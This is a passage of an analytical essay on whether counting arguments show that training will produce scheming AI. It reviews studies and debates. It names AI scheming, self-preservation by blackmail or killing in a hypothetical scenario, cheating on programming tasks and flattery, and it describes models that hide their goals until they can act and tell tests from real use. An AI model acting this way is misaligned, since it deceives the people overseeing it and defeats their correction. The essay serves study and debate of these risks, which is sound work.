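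This improves on the older argument about random minds, which is like saying that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Carlsmith grants that training will discard the AIs that perform badly, and counts only those that remain. He also notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so "count" loosely means "measure". But a network on a real computer has only finitely many possible parameter settings.

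The **strict counting argument** goes directly from "there are more schemers" to "training will probably produce a schemer". To justify that step, we could claim that gradient descent is equally likely to select any of the individual AIs that do well, or that we should treat them as equally likely because we don't know which it is more likely to select. Carlsmith isn't convinced by either claim, and compares the problem to guessing where someone called Bob went for dinner. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 83% if we treat every restaurant as equally likely, but 33% if we treat every cuisine as equally likely. The number of restaurants might affect his choice a little, but he may simply prefer Mexican food.

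Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection could overcome a large majority. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal that does well, and each step of gradient descent could at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps could cancel the schemers' advantage. His rough understanding is that a large training run may have more than a million steps. He made up the ratio, and the calculation works only if the steps favour the other goals over the schemers. Schemers also try to score well, and steps that reward both equally would not reduce the schemers' majority. But Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires may lower a schemer's score.

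The **hazy counting argument** is the one that persuades him. There seem to be many ways for an AI to be a schemer and still do well in training, so without a strong reason to think training won't produce one, he gives the possibility substantial weight. He wouldn't say the same about an AI that behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods.

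### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope replied in February 2024 with an argument that has the same form but a false conclusion. Networks **overfit** when they do well on their training data but badly on new examples. There are many more ways to overfit than to learn the right pattern, so by Carlsmith's reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. If we count from 0000 to 9999, there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs, and the answers run from 0 to 19,998. A function gives each pair one of those 19,999 answers, so the number of functions is

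19,999^(100,000,000)

which has about 430 million digits. The training data determine 992 of the answers and leave the other 99,999,008 free. If we pick a function at random from those that fit the data, its chance of getting a particular new sum right is 1 in 19,999. Its chance of getting ten particular new sums right is about 1 in 10⁴³. But the trained network did generalise to new sums.

The count also predicts that larger networks will generalise worse, since they can represent more bad functions. But Belrose and Pope report that in practice wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if developers scale the training settings properly.

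Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks to get the training examples right and a separate set of examples wrong. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data, but their accuracy on new examples was below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary network trained on the same data reached 98.5% on new examples. Ordinary training avoided the bad solutions even though their parameters were often close to the ones it found.

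This is strong evidence against treating every function that fits the data as equally likely. Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that failed on new examples just by changing what the training score rewarded, so the score also matters a great deal.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges finds the same mistake in creationist arguments that a working protein is as unlikely as a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. These arguments leave out the many small steps by which evolution produces proteins. Useful designs also tend to resemble other useful designs. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. Similarly, developers build AIs from human data and from earlier AIs, and can study each one before making the next.

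Selection can reach very rare results, but only ones it selects for. Evolution made eyes because animals that could see left more offspring. If developers select AIs for high test scores, we should expect AIs that score well, but that doesn't show whether they will also be safe in situations nobody has tested. Gyges agrees that careless developers could cause a disaster but disputes the claim that one is inevitable.

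### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and a proponent of counting arguments, replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the parody counts functions when it should count programs, since many programs can compute the same function. If some data points lie on a straight line, only one function follows that line everywhere, while a vast number of others pass through the points but leave the line elsewhere. But we can also add comments or other junk to a short program for the line in a vast number of ways, and each version counts as a separate program.

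Another commenter sketched how this could work by pretending that a network stores a one-megabyte program, or 8 million bits. Suppose a lookup table of the training data takes half of that. The other 4 million bits can be anything, which allows 2^(4,000,000) programs. If a general rule for the same data takes 1,000 bits, 7,999,000 bits are free, which allows 2^(7,999,000) programs. Programs that generalise therefore far outnumber those that memorise, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

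The simplicity prior, as we saw earlier, relies on a form of equal counting. It assumes that each bit a machine reads is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which Hubinger calls the indifference condition. Belrose and Pope object that a prior which gives exponentially more weight to short programs isn't indifferent at all. Hubinger's prior is indifferent between bits but not between functions. As with Bertrand's chord, we have to decide what to be indifferent about, and here the choice matters because indifference between bits predicts that networks generalise, while indifference between functions predicts that they don't.

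The corrected count works, but it may not favour schemers. That depends on how many bits it takes to specify a schemer compared with an AI that does well for other reasons. Real networks also aren't one-megabyte text files. Hubinger would like to count a network's actual parameter settings, but he doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do that effectively. He also acknowledges having no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks.

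Alex Turner, who had read a draft of the parody, drew a harsher conclusion in a March 2024 memo. He agreed that counting functions was the error, and thought a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of a network's parameter space leads to scheming. That would require knowing how many parameter settings produce each behaviour, including settings that are equivalent because of the network's internal symmetries. Anyone who could make this estimate could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalise. Since nobody has made it, Turner thinks the existing counts provide almost no evidence that standard language-model training will produce schemers. His conclusion doesn't cover AIs that people deliberately train to act on their own, and he does worry about people turning AIs into agents and giving them large projects.

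Some readers questioned whether counting still contributes anything once we give the possibilities unequal weights. One gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. Another reader answered that multiplying the number of possibilities by their probabilities is how we work out how likely something is. That is correct, but the argument then needs a basis for those probabilities other than ignorance.

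### What the parody leaves standing

Belrose and Pope think their parody defeats the hazy argument as well as the strict one, since there also seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

Carlsmith answered with another story about Bob, whose city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, so we think he probably ate Chinese food. Then we learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. We would have guessed that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this mistake should change our minds much about the restaurant. Similarly, Carlsmith would have given overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had tested it, and he doesn't think being wrong about that shows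 he is wrong about scheming.

The case would be different if we had seen Bob seek out Mexican food in another city. The equivalent for AI would be finding a property that training favours and schemers lack. Behaving the same way on new examples may not qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout and changes its behaviour only when it sees an opportunity. Simplicity may not qualify either, since a schemer might have a simpler goal than an honest AI.

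Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give each of them a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though the murderer wasn't chosen at random. I think this is a good defence of indifference in some cases, such as this one, where everyone would count the people in the same way. But we have no such agreement about how to divide up possible AIs.

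Another reply is that overfitting used to be a real problem. One commenter, who admitted to not knowing the history well, guessed that early attempts to train networks often failed and that networks generalise today because people worked out how to make them do so. We don't yet have equivalent techniques for preventing scheming, and we might not get many attempts to find them.

The history is mixed. Researchers widely expected networks with more parameters than data points to overfit, but later, larger networks generalised better. The improvement came partly from how networks behave, not only from developers fixing a problem. But another commenter described how developers still correct bad generalisation. They notice that an AI has learned the wrong thing, guess what was missing from its data, add more varied examples and try again.

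That method works because developers can see an overfitted network fail on new examples, but a schemer tries to pass the tests. The same difficulty came up in 2011, when people compared dangerous AIs to programs that their makers fix after a crash.

So the parody refutes any argument that relies only on one kind of function outnumbering another. It doesn't justify a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%, which would require evidence that training works against schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some, based on the kinds of function that networks tend to learn. There are also reasons to expect scheming that don't depend on counting. One reader observed that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives when someone is choosing among them.

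### What if nearly every count agrees?

In May 2026, a post on LessWrong used Bertrand's chord to argue that a "random" goal means nothing until we know the process that generates it. It compared the space of goals to a flat map of the world. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, although it is far smaller. Describing possible minds by their goals may distort proportions in the same way.

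The best reply in the comments was that it may not matter how we describe the space of possible AIs, because those that value human happiness take up little of it under almost any description. Bertrand's three methods give different probabilities that a chord is long, but if those probabilities had been 1%, 2% and 3%, we could have said that long chords were rare without choosing a method.

The post's author answered that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments". There are infinitely many ways to describe the space, so "almost none" needs a measure over descriptions, and we face the original problem again in choosing one. For any description that makes a friendly AI rare and a hostile one common, we can swap their names to get a description that does the opposite. Müller used the same move to show that every choice of reference machine is at least partly arbitrary.

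A defender can say that the swapped descriptions are contrived, because they need a lot of specific information to make friendly AIs common. The commenter offered a long bet that if AIXI were given a goal at random, with shorter goals more likely, it wouldn't be any particular odd one you named. The bet is reasonable if everyone agrees on an ordinary programming language, but most people who doubt that AI would cause extinction aren't counting on it having one particular goal. An AI might spare us for many reasons, and we would have to add up their weights.

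The commenter then proposed a space that needs no such choice, consisting of every possible parameter setting of an enormous network with a fixed design and number format. The number of settings is finite, and some presumably produce a superintelligence. The commenter expected a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly. The author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point than AIXI. Fixing the network and giving every setting equal weight avoids Bertrand's problem, but nobody has calculated what fraction of the superintelligent settings would be friendly.

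Even if the commenter is right about the fraction of possible superintelligent programs that would cause human extinction, it may be a poor guide to what people build. In the author's example, perhaps hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, because most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet the intelligent animals that evolved very often have legs, since legs are useful to them. We don't know whether training favours programs that don't kill everyone in the way that evolution favours legs.

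Still, if friendliness looks rare in every description that people find natural, someone who expects a friendly superintelligence should be able to say what would make it friendly. The commenter compared this to a growing mole with blurred edges, which is a reason to see a doctor even though it might be harmless. But doctors know from many patients how often such moles are cancerous, and we have no record of earlier superintelligences.

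### From a starting point to a forecast

We may need some starting probability anyway. The commenter asked the author to imagine a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anyone who would take that bet is not completely agnostic. The author admitted having some implied probabilities, but would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds.

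A count can supply a starting point, and Bayes' rule tells us how far evidence should move it:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the AI is harmless / probability of the evidence if it is lethal)

Suppose the odds that an AI is harmless rather than lethal start at 1 to 1,000. If we then see evidence that a harmless AI is 10,000 times as likely to produce as a lethal one, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of harmless. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000,000, the same evidence raises them only to 1 to 100. How much the starting odds matter therefore depends on how strong the evidence is.

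The commenter guessed that the odds of a random superintelligent network being friendly were about 1 to 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. Allowing for training on human text raised the commenter's overall probability of friendliness to perhaps 20%, and allowing for further training raised it to perhaps 50%. These were the first numbers that came to mind, but the final estimate depends almost entirely on the commenter's judgment of what training does.

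Small changes in training can have large effects. One participant in the 2024 debate cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI trained on a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go after it. Counting the policies that fitted the new games would not have predicted this result, because an enormous number of strange policies would also have fitted them.

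Good behaviour in training is much weaker evidence that an AI is harmless if the AI might be scheming, meaning that it behaves well to hide its real goals. If a harmless AI and a lethal one would each pass a test 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so passing any number of such tests doesn't change the odds that the AI is lethal.

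## What do we know about the AIs that training produces?

The training process determines how probable its different results are, so we don't need the principle of indifference to assign those probabilities. A training run starts from random parameters, also called weights, and fits them to a set of data. People then test the result and decide whether to keep it. Each of these stages makes some programs likely and others almost impossible. Bertrand's problem has one answer once we know that the chords come from throwing straws, and we can find that answer by experiment. We can also find the probabilities of different training results by experiment, at least for behaviour that we can test.

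### Counting weight settings

Take some behaviour *b*, such as labelling a thousand particular images correctly. Two probabilities matter:

- The **volume share** V(*b*) is the probability that a network shows *b* if we draw its weights at random and don't train it.
- The **training probability** T(*b*) is the probability that a network shows *b* after training from a random start.

Researchers can estimate both V(*b*) and T(*b*) by sampling. If 300 of 10,000 untrained networks show *b*, then V(*b*) is about 3%. For T(*b*), they train each network before testing it. They still have to choose a network design and a distribution for the weights, but they can copy the choices developers make.

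Hubinger wanted to count a network's actual parameter settings, which would give V. We could use that count to predict what people build only if V and T roughly agree among the networks that fit the training data.

People then choose which trained networks to use, which changes the odds again. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trained networks have a hidden flaw, and tests catch 90 of those and reject none of the others. The share with the flaw falls from 10% to 1.1%, or 10 of the 910 networks that remain.

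### Random weights favour simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network that reads seven binary digits and outputs one. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. In a sample of ten billion networks with random weights, some functions appeared many times. If all functions were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly not have contained the same function twice. Under a formula that fits the sample, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the probabilities of the most common and rarest functions differ by about 39 orders of magnitude.

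The common functions were simple, meaning that a compression method could describe their 128 answers briefly. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the probability of a function *f* has an upper limit of the form

V(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

where K(*f*) is an estimate of the function's complexity and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network. This looks much like the simplicity prior, although here it comes from the way networks turn weights into functions.

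Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias is the reason networks generalise by weakening it. They did this by drawing larger starting weights, which weakens the bias in networks with one type of artificial neuron. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias made significantly more mistakes when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random from all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance, as in Belrose and Pope's parody.

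The weakened networks still had a strong bias towards simplicity. Their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But this didn't outweigh the greater number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks with the stronger bias, the two effects nearly cancelled, because a function with ten more bits of complexity was about a thousand times less likely, but there were about a thousand times as many such functions. So even if we know that training favours some kind of program, we still have to know whether it favours that kind strongly enough to outweigh the greater number of other programs.

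### How much does gradient descent add?

V and T could still differ, since gradient descent doesn't pick at random from the weight settings that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and recorded how often each set of answers to the test questions appeared. They also estimated how often the same answers would come from random weights that fit the training data. The two sets of frequencies matched closely, and in both, simple functions with few errors were much more common. However, the estimate for random weights used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

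A more direct test is to find networks without gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network gets every training example right. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They repeated it with 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s and got similar results, with 83.6% accuracy for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. But Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, which made training almost stop as soon as the network fitted the examples. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check didn't improve, because scaling all the weights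 in a layer up or down doesn't change how these networks classify an image. Peleg and Hein concluded that the best networks take up only a small part of the space of networks that fit the data, and that SGD is biased towards them.

Even 83% is far better than the 50% expected from pure guessing, so the network's design matters too. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that guess-and-check still works with a different formula for scoring errors, but fails with a network designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

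Guess-and-check is too slow for larger datasets. A function that assigned labels at random would need about 65,000 tries to fit 16 images of two kinds, and about 10⁶⁰⁰ to fit 600 images of ten kinds. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) instead used a method from physics. Their program, which took more than 600 hours on some runs, moves through the possible weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The more often it has visited a level of accuracy, the less likely it is to accept a move there. The size of the correction needed to equalize visits across the levels shows how many settings have each accuracy.

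For their basic network and a standard set of handwritten digits, the accuracy on new images was:

| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Guessing among the ten digits would be right 10% of the time. The gap usually shrank as the data grew, but for a deeper network on the same digits, it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues think the usual trend explains why experiments with little data found a large advantage for SGD while others with more data found little or none. However, their networks were small, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each limited to 1 or −1.

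There is also a theorem about why random weights generalise at all. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network whose weights we draw uniformly from all the settings that fit the data. If a much smaller network could explain the data, they prove, the random one will probably generalise well once there are enough examples. The small network can sit inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, because most of the remaining weights are free to vary without spoiling its answers. This is the same reason that short programs gain weight when each one reappears with every possible piece of junk after it. Let the small network have width *w* and depth *d*, and the large one width *W* and depth *D*. With *n* examples, the error rate is then at most about

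*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If *w* is 10, *d* is 3 and *W* is 1,000, the top of this fraction is 30,000 × *D*, whereas the large network has about 1,000,000 × *D* weights. A similar result holds even if someone has corrupted a few of the training labels.

So counting weight settings works much better than counting functions. V is a rough guide to T for one kind of behaviour, which is correctly answering new questions like those in training.

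### The odds of drawing a language model at random

Turner argued that a proper counting argument would need to estimate how much of a network's parameter space leads to scheming. Nobody has done that, but Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated a volume share for a real language model. (Nora Belrose is also an author of the parody.) The model was Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million weights and is tiny by present standards. They asked how likely it is that random starting weights would give almost the same predictions as the trained model, and their answer was about

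1 in 10^360,000,000

They compare this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row.

Their method starts at the trained weights, moves in a random direction until the model's predictions have changed by a set amount, and records the distance. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the region's volume. But in a space with millions of dimensions, most of the volume can lie in a few long directions that random choices miss. Scherlis and Belrose say that the simple version is very likely to give a volume millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by favouring directions in which the predictions change slowly, but they don't know how close the new estimates are to the truth. The method also measures only the region around one trained network, although networks elsewhere in the space can compute the same function,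 such as the one we get by swapping two neurons along with all their connections.

A tiny volume share is not a sign of danger, because any particular trained network, harmless or not, is extremely unlikely to come up in a random draw. Training reaches it because gradient descent moves towards it. A counting argument would depend on the ratio between two volumes. If schemers took up 10^−359,999,990 of the space and honest models 10^−360,000,000, the ratio would be ten billion to one in favour of schemers. To detect that, we would need to know both exponents to within a few units, and the present method may be off by far more.

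Larger differences may already be detectable. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one like those of Goldstein and colleagues. As they had predicted, the poisoned network took up less volume, because it had learned something more complicated. They hope that such methods could eventually help detect scheming. But a schemer isn't necessarily more complicated in this way than an honest model, so it might take up either more or less volume.

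Developers usually train a large language model to predict text, a stage known as pretraining, before adjusting it for particular uses, so the adjustment doesn't start from random weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to pretrained weights and checked whether the model got better at various tasks. Changes to small models rarely helped. In large models, improvements were common enough that the researchers could try 5,000 random changes, combine the best resulting models, and get results competitive with standard training methods.

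But this doesn't work for every behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that random changes improved performance on a set of school mathematics problems in 12 of 18 models, but produced no improvement in any model for three of the behaviours tested. This is apparently because the regions of weights that produce those three behaviours are too narrow to hit by chance. So for later training, what matters may be which behaviours are common near the pretrained weights, not which are common in the whole space. Nobody has measured this for anything like a wish to take control.

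### The right answers and the wrong goal

In all these experiments, a network generalises if it gives the right answers to new examples from the same source as its training data. This is weak evidence about its goals, because two networks with different goals can give the same answers until they meet a case where those goals lead to different ones. Pakman and colleagues make the related point that how well a network generalises depends on what it is tested on, not only on its training data. A bias towards simple functions doesn't guarantee that the network learns the goal the developers intended, since that goal may not be the simplest one that fits the training data.

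The video game experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens. The AI was rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but had never learned the goal of getting the coin, a failure called **goal misgeneralisation**.

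The researchers had correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but it never trained on a level where the two goals differed. Researchers can correct this by moving the coin in a few training games, or by varying its position only slightly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

That is encouraging if developers know which differences to include. Here they could see that the coin and the wall always came together. For a superintelligent AI, the two goals that coincide in training might be "help people" and "do what people reward". The best cases for telling them apart may be ones in which the AI has enough power to ignore people's wishes, and developers can't safely include real examples of those in training.

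### Emergent misalignment

Training can also teach a language model more than its examples contain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model almost never did.

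The controls are more informative than the main result. A model trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. That code was just as insecure, but the assistant wasn't deceiving anyone. The model in the main experiment seems to have learned something like "be the kind of assistant that would do this to a user", which affected its answers on every subject.

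Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether this was an accident of how the training went. They tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could fit the narrow examples equally well and behave better elsewhere, and found no strong case of this. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Part of the explanation is therefore in the model's earlier training, much of which was on human writing.

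Counting possible functions wouldn't have predicted any of this, since most functions that write insecure code would answer other questions in gibberish. When the model's answers were bad, they were bad in a way people recognise, and 80% of its answers to the selected questions weren't hostile.

### Are an AI's drives alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that we should expect AIs to have preferences very different from ours. They compare training with evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring, but humans ended up liking ice cream, and nobody could easily have predicted that from the selection process. They think gradient descent will similarly produce an AI that behaves as its developers want during training, but for reasons of its own. They write that the preferences of a mature AI will be "vanishingly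 unlikely to be aligned with our own".

The best-known reply is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize. They have an interest in the question because, as they mention, critics have told them their work will destroy the world. They argue that gradient descent is more like human learning than like evolution. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network, whereas evolution can change behaviour only through the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. With human learning, you can get what you train for. For example, a child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

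This is a good objection to the comparison with ice cream, but it proves less than Barnett and colleagues want. Gradient descent had adjusted every weight of the agent that ran past the coin. Fine control over a network's weights lets developers control what it does on the training examples, but not what it does in situations those examples don't settle. The child is in a better position because humans already have a great deal in common before any lesson starts. For their argument to work, language models would need a similar head start, which training on human text might provide.

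The two sides expect different things when an AI goes wrong. If its drives are alien, it should behave well in familiar situations and depart from that in odd directions elsewhere. If they are human-like, its faults should mostly be ones we know from people. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence for alien drives:

- Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed and left messages for itself.
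- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had written.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

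Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and kill to save themselves, and Hitler was a person. They are right that this list is poor evidence for anything alien, and emergent misalignment also looks human. The strongest evidence on the other side is that models often respond strangely to exotic inputs that users design to get around their restrictions. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these responses as a guide to how a much more intelligent AI would behave in new surroundings. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to think that such an AI would face inputs chosen by an adversary. Nobody knows which view is better, because that depends on whether having great power is more like an ordinary new task or one of those exotic inputs.

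A human-like AI could still be dangerous. One reader of the essay remarked that a single human who became superintelligent would also carry a high risk of disaster, because people's preferences differ and are often selfish. Barnett and colleagues point out that the bad behaviour on the list is rare. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem willing to make humans more intelligent, and that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should also accept morally similar AIs.

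The difference between "alien" and "selfish" matters a lot for extinction. Greenblatt's estimate depended mainly on whether AIs in control would have even a slight motive to keep people alive, and most selfish people have at least that. If training on human text reliably gives AIs human-like motives, an AI might seize power without causing extinction. If training only makes AIs talk like people, the resemblance gives no protection.

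### A counting argument inside the dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that last possibility. Developers trained language models to imitate people and then to be friendly, so a model's statements that it is friendly are weak evidence about what is going on inside it. They say that many goals could make an AI play a friendly role, and that "most possible goals related to role-playing" would lead to bad or unsurvivable results if an AI pursued them hard enough.

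This is another claim about most possible goals, so it needs a measure, like the earlier ones. Barnett and colleagues answer it with a story about a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The coworker may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. We don't suspect the coworker without some specific evidence, even though one could say that most possible goals related to sharing biscuits aren't generous.

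The story works because millions of colleagues have brought food to offices, and almost none of it contained poison. We have something like T for biscuits, so we ignore the count. For AIs we have a partial record of this kind. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in training, and that we rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. This is evidence against the idea that current models are all badly disguised enemies. It is much weaker evidence about agents that work for long periods without supervision, since a chatbot answering a question about cooking has little opportunity to do anything else.

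They also complain that the theory is unfalsifiable, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that good behaviour, bad behaviour and human-like behaviour are all compatible with it. The complaint is fair for present systems. If the theory fits any behaviour we might see from an AI today, then the behaviour we do see, including the six examples, can't be evidence for it. But that doesn't make the theory false. A commenter on the essay objected that some arguments about risk are about logic, and that there are good reasons to expect certain behaviour to appear only in very capable systems.

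### From present systems to superintelligent ones

By a standard statistical rule, if something hasn't happened in *N* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/*N*. A million conversations without a disaster would put the rate below about three in a million for conversations like those. The rule gives no limit for kinds of situations that aren't in the sample. The agent in the video game could have collected the coin in a million levels where it was by the wall, and that record wouldn't limit how often the agent would miss a coin placed elsewhere.

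A superintelligent AI would almost by definition face new situations, because it would have options that no earlier system had. We can't learn from present models what they would do if they could take over the world and knew it. Models might also become better at telling tests from real situations. Developers may also come to rely less on training models to imitate human text and more on rewarding success at long tasks. That could weaken the tendency towards human-like motives, and we would have to measure T again for the new method.

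Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill us or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Every safety method therefore has to work the first time it matters. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They say that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, yet it couldn't wipe out humanity. They argue that AIs should pass through the same middle range, and that developers could find and correct problems on the way, as OpenAI did with each version from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to answer the suggestion that progress might be slow. If you tried to enslave young dragons, it wouldn't matter how quickly they grew up, because once mature they would all "look at each other and nod" and roast you.

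In the dragon story, a problem stays hidden throughout the middle of the range because the dragons wait until they are strong enough. Barnett and colleagues assume that it will be visible there in a mild form. The coin experiment partly supports them, because the wrong goal became obvious as soon as someone moved the coin, and the agent did not try to hide it. But the agent did not recognize that it was being tested, and an AI in the middle of the range probably would. The same commenter added that even when researchers produce a warning sign in a weaker model, people tend to dismiss it as the product of an artificial set-up.
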